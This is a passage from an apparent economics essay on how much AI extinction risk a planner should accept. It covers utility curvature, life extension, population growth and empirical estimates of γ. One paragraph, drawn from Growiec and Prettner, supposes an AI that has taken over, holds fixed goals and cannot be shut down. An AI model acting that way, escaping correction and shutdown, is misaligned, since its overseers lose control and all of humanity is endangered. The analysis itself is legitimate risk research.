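All this depends on the value of a life-year rising with income, a prediction that much of the evidence contradicts. If v stayed constant as people got richer, the planner would hold the yearly risk constant too, and extinction would again be certain eventually.

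### Danger from the speed of development

Some of the danger from AI may be what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk, which comes from introducing new systems and mostly ends once people have learned to live with them. If the risk from each new technology doesn't depend on how many others arrive at the same time, speeding up development would bring a catastrophe forward without changing its probability. Trammell and Aschenbrenner place Jones's 2016 model of dangerous technologies and his later work on AI in this group. If simultaneous developments make each other more dangerous, speeding up raises the total risk, at least when the planner does nothing in response. If transition risk is the only danger, halting development altogether is safest.

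2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business website, quotes a passage from the 2025 version about societies that face both kinds of risk. According to the passage, a finite growth rate may minimise total risk, and that rate is above zero whenever existing technology is dangerous. 2PM takes the paper to mean that slowing down usually increases the danger. That does not follow from the passage, since the safest rate could be above zero but below the current one.

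A planner who responds with more safety spending can make faster development safer. Let ζ be the percentage by which yearly risk rises when development speeds up by 1%. In the 2024 version, once safety spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers total risk if

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1).

With β = 2, the limit on ζ is 5 for γ = 1.5, 3 for γ = 2 and 2 for γ = 3. Higher curvature therefore narrows the range of cases in which going faster is safer here, although it helps survival when the danger comes from existing technology.

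Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula understates the cost of protecting against several dangers at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases can guard against accidents at many laboratories, but each laboratory still needs its own safety equipment.

Their results also concern technology as a whole. AI could speed up the design of pathogens more than the development of vaccines, in which case the argument for general progress would not apply. They show that if protective measures improve on a fixed schedule, faster growth in dangerous technology can reduce the chance of long-run survival from a positive number to zero. They also do not oppose strict regulation, since limits on dangerous technology are one way risk falls in their model.

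Real governments may also buy far less safety than the planner would. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, gives several reasons in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). Companies profit from more capable technology, while much of the benefit of protection goes to rivals, other countries and people not yet born. Each government can hope that another will pay. A society could therefore become rich enough to want much more safety without getting it.

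### When society can neither stop nor pay for safety

Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that has taken over, has fixed goals, and does not recognise that growth is making extinction more likely. Nobody can shut it down or spend money on protection. In one version, the yearly risk is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so steady growth raises the risk by the same amount every year and extinction is eventually certain.

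Even so, a planner with nearly logarithmic utility would accept some versions of this future. At 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the highest acceptable risk starts at about 0.9% a year, which gives humanity an expected 52 years. (Both numbers use the level of today's consumption implied by their other results.) They conclude that the planner would never accept this future at γ = 1.5 or 2. That is slightly too strong for γ = 1.5, where the same inputs allow a risk that starts at about 0.004% a year.

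In a second version, the yearly risk rises towards a maximum. Again with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the highest acceptable maximum is 1.7% for log utility, 0.009% for γ = 1.5 and 0.00004% for γ = 2. These figures use an unusual zero point for utility, which accounts for much of the drop as γ rises. With v₀ = 6 and a constant yearly risk, the limits for the same three cases are 2.3%, 0.5% and 0.25%.

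Under log utility, patience raises the highest acceptable one-time risk, but it has the opposite effect in the second version, where the danger never ends. Lowering the discount rate from 5% to 0.2% reduces the highest acceptable maximum risk from 2% to 0.4% a year, because the planner gives more weight to distant centuries that humanity will probably not live to see.

A planner can accept much more risk if it is able to stop using the AI. With v₀ = 6, γ = 2, 30% growth with AI, and ordinary growth and discounting at 2%, a planner who could never turn the AI off should reject a constant yearly risk above 0.13%. A planner who could shut it down safely at any time should be willing to start at any yearly risk below about 2.2%, but should run it only very briefly if the risk is near that limit.

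## Longer lives and larger populations as gains outside the ceiling

When γ is above one, the upper limit ū applies to the utility of one person in one year. The utility function doesn't limit the number of years lived, so each extra year, whether lived by an existing person or an additional one, adds a full u(c) to total welfare. With γ = 2 and v₀ = 6, an extra year at today's standard of living adds six units, while even infinite consumption adds at most one unit to an existing year of life.

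Jones expects that an AI able to raise growth to 10% would also produce medical advances. He therefore recalculates his ceilings for an AI that also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%. In his model, life expectancy is one divided by the death rate, so it doubles from 100 years to 200.

| Curvature γ | 10% growth, death rate unchanged | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate unchanged | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
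|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2 and γ = 3, the medical gain matters far more than the difference between 10% growth and infinite consumption.

### Where the 30% comes from

With infinite consumption, flow utility is ū in every year, so welfare per person now alive is ū/r, where r is the effective discount rate. The death rate is part of r, and halving it lowers r from 2% to 1.5%. The lowest acceptable chance of survival is then the product of two factors:

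1 − δ* = (r with AI / r without AI) × (1 − the ceiling from consumption alone).

The first factor is 1.5/2, or 0.75, so the longer lives justify a 25% risk on their own. At γ = 2 the second factor is 0.929 and the product is 0.696, which gives the ceiling of 30.4%. At γ = 3 the second factor is 0.974 and the ceiling is 26.9%. Only the second factor depends on γ, so the ceiling cannot fall below 25% however large γ is.

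An AI that halved the death rate but left growth at 2% would justify almost as much risk, with limits of 28.4% under log utility, 25.8% at γ = 2 and 25.4% at γ = 3. These are slightly above 25% because people who live longer see more of the ordinary growth. At γ = 2, cutting the death rate from 1% to 0.86%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 116, would be worth as much as infinite consumption.

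The calculation assumes that the death rate falls on the day society adopts the AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then take time to reach most of the world. If the death rate fell 20 years after society took the extinction risk, the 25% would shrink to about 18%.

Another simplification works in the opposite direction. A constant death rate of 1% gives people of every age another 100 years on average, but Jones's value of life assumes 40 more years, which corresponds to a death rate of 2.5%. For a person with that death rate and a time preference of 1%, halving the death rate would justify an extinction risk of 36%.

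### Why patience now raises the ceiling

As the planner gives more weight to the distant future, the ceiling rises if AI brings medical advances and falls towards zero if it doesn't. Jones lowers time preference minus the birth rate from 1% to −0.45%. Halving the death rate then cuts r from 0.55% to 0.05%, a factor of eleven, which justifies a 91% risk before any gain in consumption. With a singularity as well, the ceiling is 91.2% at γ = 2 and 91.0% at γ = 3. With a singularity but no change in the death rate, the same planner would accept a risk of 3.1% at γ = 2 and 0.9% at γ = 3.

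Population growth produces these very high figures. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so the lower death rate permanently raises annual population growth by half a percentage point. After 1,000 years there are about 150 times as many people as there would have been without AI, and the planner hardly discounts them.

Jones thinks this feature is unimportant and gives a simpler example without it. Suppose that N people are born each year, that each lives for LE years with constant flow utility, and that the planner does not discount. Expected welfare is proportional to

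(1 − δ) × N × LE × u(c).

Doubling life expectancy then justifies a risk of up to 50%, whatever γ is. A very patient planner might therefore still accept a large risk in exchange for longer lives. But 50% is well below 91%, so the acceptable risk depends a good deal on what happens to births.

The gain from longer lives also depends on how people value their own later years. In another version of the model, Jones separates the rate at which people discount their own lives from the rate at which society discounts future generations. If people discount their own lives by 1% a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years raises the value of a life by only a third. An AI that did this and also delivered a singularity would justify an extinction risk of up to 25%, the same risk that the longer lives would justify by themselves.

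### Larger populations

A planner who adds up everyone's welfare can gain just as much from extra births as from fewer deaths. If AI multiplied the population by k at today's standard of living, the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 1 − 1/k, which is 50% for a doubling and 90% for a tenfold increase. The model sets no upper limit on k, so the total gain is unlimited even when each person's utility is bounded.

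Tom Houlden (2024), in a forum post about Jones's paper, adds population growth to the model in which the danger lasts as long as the AI is in use. He suggests that it might come from medicine, settlement of other planets or digital minds. If the population grows at a rate n while the AI runs, the planner should stop when

v(c) = g/(δ − n).

The planner subtracts population growth directly from the yearly extinction risk. With γ = 2, 10% economic growth and a 1% yearly risk, population growth of 0.5% lengthens the optimal period of AI use from 4.5 years to 11 and raises the total extinction risk from 4% to 10%. If population growth is at least as high as the yearly risk, the planner never has a reason to stop, even though extinction is then certain eventually. Houlden recalls a similar, notorious result in which a planner who maximises expected total welfare will accept any number of coin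 tosses that each either destroy humanity or slightly more than double its welfare.

The blogger harsimony (2024) tries to prevent this by making extra people less valuable as the population grows. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, AI delivers a singularity and also raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The highest extinction risk worth taking is 52% if every additional person counts fully, 36% if the planner values the logarithm of population, and 8% if the value of population follows a CRRA function with an upper limit. In the last case, the value of extra people is bounded, like the value of extra consumption, and 8% is about the risk that infinite consumption alone would justify.

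The logarithmic version mistakenly gives today's population no value. To simplify the mathematics, harsimony sets that population to 1, on the grounds that shifting a utility function changes nothing. But the logarithm of 1 is zero, which is also the value of extinction. If the planner instead starts with 8 billion people, the same approach gives a ceiling of about 10% at γ = 2 and 3% time preference.

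### Are a death and an extinction in the same units?

Jones's high ceilings depend on the assumption that the planner can trade ordinary mortality against extinction risk one for one. He argues that a person's chance of surviving T years is e^(−(δ+m)T), where δ is the yearly extinction risk and m the ordinary death rate, so only the sum of the two matters to that person. Jones therefore describes mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units".

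The argument is sound for one self-interested person, but the benefit comes late. Someone who takes a 25% risk of death today to halve a 1% annual death rate is less likely to be alive at any date in the next 57 years than someone who refuses, and more likely to be alive at any date after that.

For a family or a species the two risks differ, because people have children. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, work out how much each risk reduces the weight of next year's utility. Let m be the yearly chance that a given person dies, M the yearly chance that everyone dies, and b the birth rate. With no other reason for discounting, the weight is

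- (1 − M)(1 − m) for a selfish person, and
- (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b) for someone who cares equally about all their descendants.

If births exactly replace deaths, (1 − m)(1 + b) equals one and the second expression becomes 1 − M, which depends on extinction risk but not on individual mortality. A population in which each person separately faces a 1% chance of death every year can last indefinitely. But if the 1% chance is of an event that kills everyone, the probability of extinction within a century is 63%.

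This changes the ceiling greatly. Suppose a family line keeps a constant size, faces a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year and does not discount the future for any other reason. At γ = 2, infinite consumption justifies a one-time extinction risk of at most 0.7%, and halving the death rate does not raise that limit. A selfish person with 1% time preference would accept a risk of up to 30.4% for the same AI.

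Jones's planner values lives much as someone concerned with a whole family line would. The planner adds up flow utility across everyone alive, and so is indifferent between one life of 200 years and two successive lives of 100. Longer lives count only because they make the population larger. If the birth rate fell by as much as the death rate, total welfare would not change, and the singularity ceiling at γ = 2 would return to 7.1%.

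The next table leaves out consumption gains and shows how much extinction risk is worth taking just to cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5%.

| Whose welfare counts, and how | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| One person, with 1% time preference | 25% |
| One person, with no time preference | 50% |
| Everyone, no discounting, same number of births each year | 50% |
| Everyone, Jones's low discounting, same birth rate per person | 91% |
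| Everyone, with births falling so that population does not change | 0% |
| The average utility of the people alive each year | 0% |

The zeros are also hard to accept, because they imply that a newborn child fully compensates for the death of someone else. Most people don't think about dying that way. Growiec and Prettner also consider an intermediate case based on genes, in which one birth for each death offsets only part of the loss because a child carries about half of a parent's genes.

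Jones accepts that treating extinction as worse than the individual deaths it involves would lower his ceilings. How far they would fall depends on what people value. Someone who wants both to live longer and for humanity to continue would choose a ceiling between the extremes in the table, but neither paper offers a way to find it.

### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom avoids the question of births by leaving out future generations. He asks when people now alive should want superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, if they care about their own remaining years. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If AI kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. Compared with never building it, superintelligence then raises life expectancy if the risk x of immediate universal death satisfies

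(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or x below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Neither figure includes any gain in consumption, so the disagreement between someone who accepts 97% and someone who accepts 33% is entirely about medicine.

The 97% limit also depends on valuing a year in the 30th century as much as next year. At Bostrom's medium discount rate of 3%, the same comparison gives a limit of 44%.

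In some of his calculations, life after superintelligence is also two or ten times as good as life now. Bounded utility makes this hard to achieve through wealth. At γ = 2 and v₀ = 6, infinite consumption raises flow utility by only a sixth, and doubling it through consumption alone would require γ to be no higher than about 1.17. The improvement would have to come mostly from something other than consumption, such as better health.

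Extra years of life might lose value as they accumulate, as extra consumption does. Bostrom doubts that many people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die at once, even with $10,000 added to the prize. Jones's example puts this gamble exactly at the limit of what is acceptable. Bostrom takes a curvature of 0.26 for years of life from studies in health economics. With that value, doubling a lifespan justifies a risk of up to 40% instead of 50%. His 97% limit on acceptable risk falls to 93%, or to 35% if people also discount the future at 3% a year.

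With a curvature of 0.26, the value of a long life still has no upper limit. On the view Bostrom calls "full cup", a person gains little from living much beyond 70. The value of longevity would then have its own limit, and the case for accepting large risks would be much weaker, especially for the young. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

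The same-units assumption is least plausible in Bostrom's simplest model. He notes that the probability of doom can also be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the certain death of 96 people in every 100 would be worth accepting if the other four could expect to live for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise even though nearly everyone would lose.

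The 97% also assumes the alternative is never building superintelligence. In Bostrom's model of timing, people can instead wait while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year and people do not discount the future, they should launch only once it is below about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, they would wait a little over nine years.

Critics still expect people to use *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for speed. In the forum discussion of the paper, one commenter objects that the sum of life-years leaves out almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replies that he does not claim the interests of existing people are the right standard, only that they may be one part of it. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the accelerationism he finds in the paper abhorrent, although he is 58 and Bostrom's model implies that older people should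 generally prefer an earlier launch than younger people.

Someone who cares only about people now alive still has reason to spend on safety, because Jones's case for safety spending mostly holds even if future generations are given no weight.

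## Measured values of curvature and what they can show

Economists' estimates of γ fall on both sides of one, so the data do not settle whether utility has an upper limit. Researchers cannot observe marginal utility directly, so they look at something that should depend on it, such as how many hours people work or how satisfied they are with their lives, and work out which γ would produce the pattern they see.

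### Working hours

When wages rise, each hour of work buys more, which is a reason to work longer. But workers are also richer and need extra goods less, which is a reason to take more time off. The faster marginal utility falls, the stronger the reason to take time off.

If someone lives entirely on wages and their wage rises by 1% while their hours stay the same, their consumption also rises by 1% and its marginal utility falls by γ percent. The pay for one more hour is then worth about (1 − γ) percent more to them. They therefore work longer if γ is below one, work less if γ is above one, and keep the same hours if γ equals one, which is log utility.

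Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, extended this reasoning to people who also have unearned income. In the simplest version of his formula,

γ = (1 + y/e) × I/S,

where y is unearned income and e is earnings. I is the cut in hours that people make because a higher wage makes them richer, and S is the increase they make because each hour pays better. In the United States, unearned income is about half of earnings. If I and S cancel, so that wages have no effect on hours, γ is therefore 1.5.

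Chetty applied his method to 33 sets of estimates from sources including tax reforms, lottery winners and the decline in working hours over the past century. The average γ was 0.71, and the values ranged from 0.15 to 1.78.

The simple formula understates γ if consumption is worth more to people while they are working. They might then keep working after a pay rise even if they had little need for more goods. To see how large this effect could be, Chetty looked at how much people cut spending when they lose a job, become disabled or retire. The falls were mostly small, and part of the fall after a job loss seemed to come from poor insurance. Allowing for the largest effect he thought plausible raised the average γ to 0.97. γ could exceed 2 only if higher wages reduced hours more sharply than any of the 33 sets of estimates implied.

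An average of 0.97 is too close to one to show whether utility is bounded. The upper bound of 2 is more informative because it counts against γ = 3, one of the values for which Jones reports ceilings.

### Life satisfaction at different incomes

A more direct approach is to ask people to rate their happiness or life satisfaction on a scale and compare the ratings at different incomes. If each step on the scale represents the same amount of utility, the curve that fits the ratings has the same shape as the utility function.

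Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, estimated γ, the curvature of utility, from six large surveys that covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They compared people aged 30 to 55, controlling for sex, age, education, employment and marital status. The estimates from individual surveys ranged from 1.19 to 1.34. The combined estimate was 1.26, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.16 to 1.37. The whole interval is above one, where utility is bounded.

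This result depends on how people use the scale. In an older experiment on hearing, people who rated the length of noises from 1 to 7 squeezed the longer ones together near the top, while people who could answer with any number gave ratings roughly proportional to the true length. If people also squeeze the top of a happiness scale, extra income will seem to lose its value faster than it does. Layard and colleagues found some evidence of this, since the answers of happier people varied less than those of unhappier ones. Correcting for it lowered their estimate only slightly, to 1.24.

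Matthew Killingsworth found a curvature of one in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021), using 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults. Well-being rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, as steeply for high earners as for low earners. In *Subjective Well-Being and Income* (2013), Stevenson and Wolfers found roughly the same pattern within countries and between rich and poor ones, and no income at which well-being stopped rising.

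These findings are closer to those of Layard and colleagues than they look. At γ = 1.26, each doubling of income adds about 16% less well-being than the one before, rather than the same amount, as at γ = 1. A difference that small is hard to detect in noisy survey answers, but it determines whether utility has an upper limit.

Killingsworth later compared his sample with two groups of very wealthy people from earlier studies. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires?*, people on low incomes rated their life satisfaction just above 4 out of 7, and the wealthiest groups rated theirs close to 6. BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) puts people earning about $100,000 a year at 4.6. The gap in satisfaction between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between people on middle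 and low incomes.

With log utility, if a low income is $20,000 and a middle income $75,000, the wealthy would need about $4 million a year to produce a gap that large. Some of the richest Americans may consume that much, but Moneywise reports that some of the millionaires in the comparison had total assets of $3 million to $7.9 million. Taken at face value, their answers suggest that satisfaction rises faster than the logarithm of income, which would put γ below one.

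The data on the very rich are too sparse to support that conclusion. Killingsworth's comparison does not show that money caused the difference, because people who become rich may differ from others in many ways. When Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues reviewed earlier research on the happiness of millionaires, they found only one sample, of 49 people from the 1983 Forbes list of the wealthiest Americans, who were somewhat happier than average earners from the same areas.

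A happiness scale with a highest answer also cannot show that utility is unbounded. In the American survey that Layard and colleagues used, each additional unit of log income near the average is associated with 0.7 more points of happiness on a scale from 0 to 10. At that rate, a person who answers 7 would reach 10 after a 73-fold rise in income, and any further gain in utility would not change the answer.

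These surveys are also hard to apply to AI because it would make everyone richer at once. Rich people may be more satisfied partly because they have more than their neighbours, an advantage that general growth would not provide. Layard and colleagues removed differences between countries and years from their data, so they could not test whether a whole country becomes happier as it grows. Stevenson and Wolfers's comparison between countries suggests that income itself matters, but rich countries also differ from poor ones in their governments, health care and much else.

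### Taxes, saving and insurance

Income taxes reveal something about curvature if governments try to take the same amount of utility from everyone. Let a be the share of income that a person pays in tax, and m the share they would pay of one extra pound. Equal sacrifice with CRRA utility then requires

γ = log(1 − m) / log(1 − a).

For someone who pays 25% of their income in tax, and 35% of an extra pound, this method gives a γ of 1.5. Under a flat tax, the marginal rate m equals the average rate a, so γ is exactly one. Any progressive income tax takes a rising share of income, so it gives a γ above one, where utility is bounded.

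Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, estimated the elasticity at about 1.5 from recent British tax schedules and nearly 1.6 from those of 1949 to 2010. These estimates assume that governments set taxes so that every taxpayer gives up the same amount of utility. But governments also design taxes to raise money, encourage work and win votes, and nobody can check whether they aim for equal sacrifice without first assuming a utility function.

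Groom and Maddison also looked at saving. People with a high γ dislike uneven consumption over time, so they are less willing to postpone spending when interest rates rise. In the standard model,

consumption growth = (interest rate − time preference) / γ.

In the British data, a real interest rate one percentage point higher went with consumption growth about 0.63 points higher, which gives a γ of about 1.6. Insurance data can also be used to estimate γ, because a more cautious person will insure more at the same price. The share of their wealth that British people insure gives a higher figure, about 2.2.

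Groom and Maddison combined the British evidence, including a survey-based estimate, and got 1.53, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.44 to 1.61. This narrow interval depends on the hypothesis that all their methods measure the same number, which they could not reject. When they allowed the true value to differ between methods, the interval widened to between 1.36 and 1.83.

Both intervals exclude a value of one, which makes this the strongest statistical case for bounded utility among these studies. But the evidence covers only one country and ordinary incomes, and almost any modern income tax would have produced a tax estimate above one.

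### Choices under risk

Estimates from risky choices vary much more. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collects 1,021 of them from 92 studies. These studies infer people's attitude to risk from how consumption changes over time, using models that separate attitude to risk from attitude to timing.

Published estimates of curvature are typically too high because researchers are more likely to publish some results than others. After correcting for this, Elminejad and colleagues found a mean curvature of 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance. They also found that economists who assume a value in their models tend to choose one larger than the estimates support. Levy's range of 0.75 to 1.15, which he derived from gambles over realistic amounts of wealth, is close to the economics mean.

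The higher values in finance partly reflect an old puzzle, which is that shares have earned so much more than safe bonds that investors would have to be extremely cautious to need such a large reward for the risk. Layard and colleagues note that explaining this gap through falling marginal utility alone would take a γ of 30 or more. In Jones's calibration, with γ = 30, infinite consumption would be worth only about $1,400 a year to the average American, which is an implausible measure of what wealth can do for people.

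Something other than curvature must therefore explain part of people's caution. Chetty reaches the same conclusion from working hours, since people with a very high γ would work far less when their wages rose. The way people treat small probabilities may be one cause. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the British finance ministry, cites research on car and home insurance in which distorted probabilities account for much of the apparent aversion to risk.

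Another candidate is spending that people cannot change quickly. Suppose a household spends half its income on a mortgage. If its income falls by 10%, it has to cut everything else by 20%, which hurts more than cutting all its spending by 10%. After a much larger change in income, it would move house and spread the adjustment more evenly. *Consumption Commitments, Unemployment Durations, and Local Risk Aversion*, an earlier paper by Chetty, presents a model of this in which people are more averse to moderate risks than to large ones. AI-driven growth would be a very large change, so a γ inferred from car insurance or unemployment may be too high for it.

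### What people pay to stay alive

Evidence on how people trade consumption against survival gives another estimate of γ. In Jones's formula, a 1% rise in income raises the dollar value of a life-year by γ + 1/v percent. With v₀ = 6, γ is therefore the measured percentage increase in that value minus 0.17.

The 0.5% to 1% in most of the comparisons that Hammitt and colleagues reviewed implies a γ between about 0.3 and 0.8. The 1.5% to 2% for the United States between 1940 and 1980 implies a γ between 1.3 and 1.8. Chetty mentions that Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist, used estimates of this kind in 2005 to set a bound on γ.

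Some well-known work on the value of life has used a γ below one. In *The Quantity and Quality of Life and the Evolution of World Inequality* (2005), Gary Becker, Tomas Philipson and Rodrigo Soares added gains in life expectancy to the usual comparison of incomes between countries. They took their γ of 0.8 from research on saving, so it is not an independent estimate. But their work shows that economists can value lives in money without assuming that utility has an upper limit.

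A γ of 0.8 is hard to combine with a v₀ of 6, because at that γ any v₀ above 5 implies that a life with no consumption is better than death. Someone who prefers γ = 0.8 therefore has a reason to choose a lower v₀ too, and lowering either parameter raises the acceptable risk.

### Expert opinion and official guidance

Governments need a value of γ to compare costs and benefits at different dates, because an extra pound will be worth less to people in a richer future. Researchers have therefore surveyed experts on the discount rates governments should use.

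Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, surveyed more than 200 experts and asked about γ separately from time preference. The mean answer was 1.35, but the median and the most common answer were both 1. At least half of respondents therefore chose a value at which utility has no upper limit. The experts were probably not thinking about infinite consumption, and most did not rely on the simple formula containing γ when they recommended a discount rate.

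Freeman and Groom ran a smaller survey for their 2026 review. The median answer was again 1, but 1.4 among respondents they classed as experts. One respondent wanted to keep the value at 1 while calling it "more supposition than rooted in sound evidence". The review also cites a survey of philosophers, whose median answer was 1.25.

HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, part of the British government's manual for judging public spending, assumes a curvature of 1 and cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. In June 2026, Freeman and Groom recommended raising it to 1.25, within a plausible range of 1 to 1.5. They describe this as a deliberate compromise between evidence from British behaviour and expert opinion. American guidance issued in 2023 used 1.4, and a French benchmark is 2.

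Raising curvature from 1 to 1.25 makes only a modest difference for ordinary public projects. At the 1.5% growth rate that Freeman and Groom expect, it raises the discount rate by less than 0.4 percentage points. For a singularity with no other growth, the same change lowers the largest acceptable extinction risk from 100% to 40%. An estimate of curvature that is precise enough for deciding whether to build a railway may therefore be far too imprecise for setting a limit on extinction risk.

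### One number for different attitudes

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. In the CRRA formula, γ determines how much people dislike both risk and uneven consumption over time. When a planner adds up everyone's utility, γ also determines how much the planner dislikes inequality. A real person might refuse risky investments but be happy to live frugally at 30 and lavishly at 60, a combination the formula does not allow.

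Freeman and Groom stress that the equality between these attitudes is an assumption of the model, not an empirical finding. They cite a survey of older Americans in which people's risk tolerance was essentially unrelated to their willingness to move consumption between dates. The table shows some of the other estimates they collected.

| Attitude | Evidence | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Laboratory lotteries for real money | 0.3 to 0.5 |
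| Risk | Lotteries with a representative sample of Danes | 0.74 |
| Risk | Older Americans' choices between hypothetical lifetime incomes | about 4 |
| Timing | British household spending | about 1.3 |
| Timing | People who own assets, from a review of 169 studies | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| Timing | British mortgage choices | about 10 |
| Inequality | Taxes within countries | 1 to 2 |
| Inequality | Foreign aid | 0.4 to 0.7 |

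Some of these differences have little to do with how fast the value of extra consumption falls. Under this method, the small amount of foreign aid rich countries give implies that an extra dollar is worth only moderately more to the poor, but voters there may simply care less about foreigners. Similarly, homeowners may ignore a better mortgage because comparing offers is tedious.

The limit on acceptable extinction risk depends on how much better a very rich life is than an ordinary one. Life satisfaction data come closest to measuring this, despite the problems with the scale. Saving and investment choices are weaker evidence, because they reveal it only if the same γ describes people's attitudes to timing and risk.

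Separating attitudes to risk from attitudes to wealth could also lower the ceiling on acceptable extinction risk, because a society might put no upper limit on the value of wealth and still be more averse to risk than expected utility allows. Estimates of γ from wages or happiness would not reveal this extra aversion.

### Incomes beyond the data

Even a precise estimate of γ would cover only the incomes researchers have observed. Killingsworth said in Nautilus' *Does More Money Make Us Happier?* (2023) that his data were good up to about $500,000 a year. That is 12.5 times average consumption in Jones's calibration, and the average American would reach it after about 25 years of 10% growth. Layard and colleagues' estimates did not extend as high. They excluded people whose incomes were in the top or bottom 5% for someone with their characteristics, because they suspected measurement errors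 and temporary changes in income.

An upper limit on utility depends on what happens at all higher levels of consumption. Suppose that utility is logarithmic up to 100 times today's average and has γ = 2 beyond that point. With v₀ = 6, flow utility at 100 times today's consumption is

6 + log 100 = 10.6.

Marginal utility there is 1/100. Beyond that point it falls to a quarter with each doubling, so at consumption c it equals 100/c². Adding it up from 100 to infinity gives exactly one more unit:

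∫₁₀₀^∞ (100/c²) dc = 1.

The upper limit on utility is therefore 11.6. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, the largest extinction risk worth taking for infinite consumption is 1 − 6/11.6, or 48%. If utility had stayed logarithmic, the largest risk worth taking would have been 100%. A researcher with perfect data on everyone who consumes up to $4 million a year would measure γ = 1 in both cases.

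The answer depends a good deal on where the logarithm ends.

| Utility is logarithmic up to | Upper limit ū | Risk ceiling for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Today's average | 7 | 14.3% |
| 10 times today's average | 9.3 | 35.5% |
| 100 times | 11.6 | 48.3% |
| 1,000 times | 13.9 | 56.9% |
| 1 million times | 20.8 | 71.2% |
| Any level | none | 100% |

The exact curvature beyond that point matters less, as long as it is well above one. In the example with 100 times today's consumption, the ceiling is 52% if γ rises to 1.5 and 46% if it rises to 3.

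Ordinary growth lowers these figures only moderately, because it takes a long time to bring people near the limit of utility. At 2% a year, consumption takes about 230 years to rise 100-fold. With an effective discount rate of 2%, this growth lowers the 48% ceiling to 40%. If γ = 2 at every level of consumption, it halves the ceiling.

The unobserved part of the utility curve also matters when growth is fast but finite. If AI permanently raised growth from 2% to 10%, consumption would reach 100 times today's level after 46 years. The highest extinction risk worth taking would be 25% if γ rose to 2 at that point, and 36% if utility remained logarithmic.

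Measuring a γ above one would not prove that utility is bounded either. Suppose that γ is 2 up to 100 times today's consumption and utility is logarithmic from there on. Utility then has no upper limit, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. But marginal utility is so low by then that multiplying consumption by another billion would raise the ceiling only from 14.2% to 16.6%. A measured γ of 2 would therefore support a low ceiling for any realistic gain in consumption, even if utility is unbounded, while a measured γ of 1 would leave the ceiling for very large gains uncertain.

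The existing estimates are more useful for gains within the range of observed incomes. An immediate tenfold rise in consumption, to about $400,000 a year, would justify an extinction risk of up to 28% at γ = 1, 22% at Layard and colleagues' estimate of 1.26, and 19% at γ = 1.5. For infinite consumption, the maximum justified risk falls from 100% at γ = 1 to 25% at γ = 1.5.

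## Arguments for and against bounded utility

Nobody consumes enough to show whether utility eventually levels off, so economists and philosophers also argue from principle about whether it does. They ask how a reasonable person would choose between gambles with enormous prizes, and reject utility functions that imply absurd choices.

### The St Petersburg game

The oldest argument for bounded utility comes from a coin-tossing game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The first heads comes on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ and pays 2ⁿ dollars, so each possible toss adds $1 to the expected winnings, making them infinite. Yet few people would pay much to play. In 1728 the mathematician Gabriel Cramer wrote that no reasonable man would give 20 ducats for a version of this game.

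Ten years later Daniel Bernoulli proposed log utility as the solution. The expected logarithm of the prize is log 4, so a player with log utility and no other money would value the game at only $4.

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that larger prizes bring the problem back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* gives an example in which the prizes are $10², $10⁴, $10⁸ and so on, each the square of the one before. If utility is the base-10 logarithm, these prizes are worth 2, 4 and 8 units. Each possible toss then adds one unit to expected utility, and the total is again infinite. The same method works for any utility function without an upper limit, because for every n there is some prize worth at least 2ⁿ units.

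Peters (2011) argues in *Menger 1934 revisited* that mathematical errors in Menger's paper invalidate its conclusion about log utility. But the argument for a limit requires only that the prizes in this example have infinite expected utility, and they do regardless of any errors in Menger's paper.

If utility is bounded, no gamble can have an expected utility above ū. For example, if γ is 2 and v₀ is 6, a gamble that multiplies consumption by e², e⁴, e⁸ and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, is about as good as a certain 14-fold rise in consumption.

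The argument for a limit has three premises:

1. People should rank all gambles by expected utility, including gambles with infinitely many possible prizes.
2. No gamble should be so good that even the tiniest chance of it is better than any ordinary outcome for certain.
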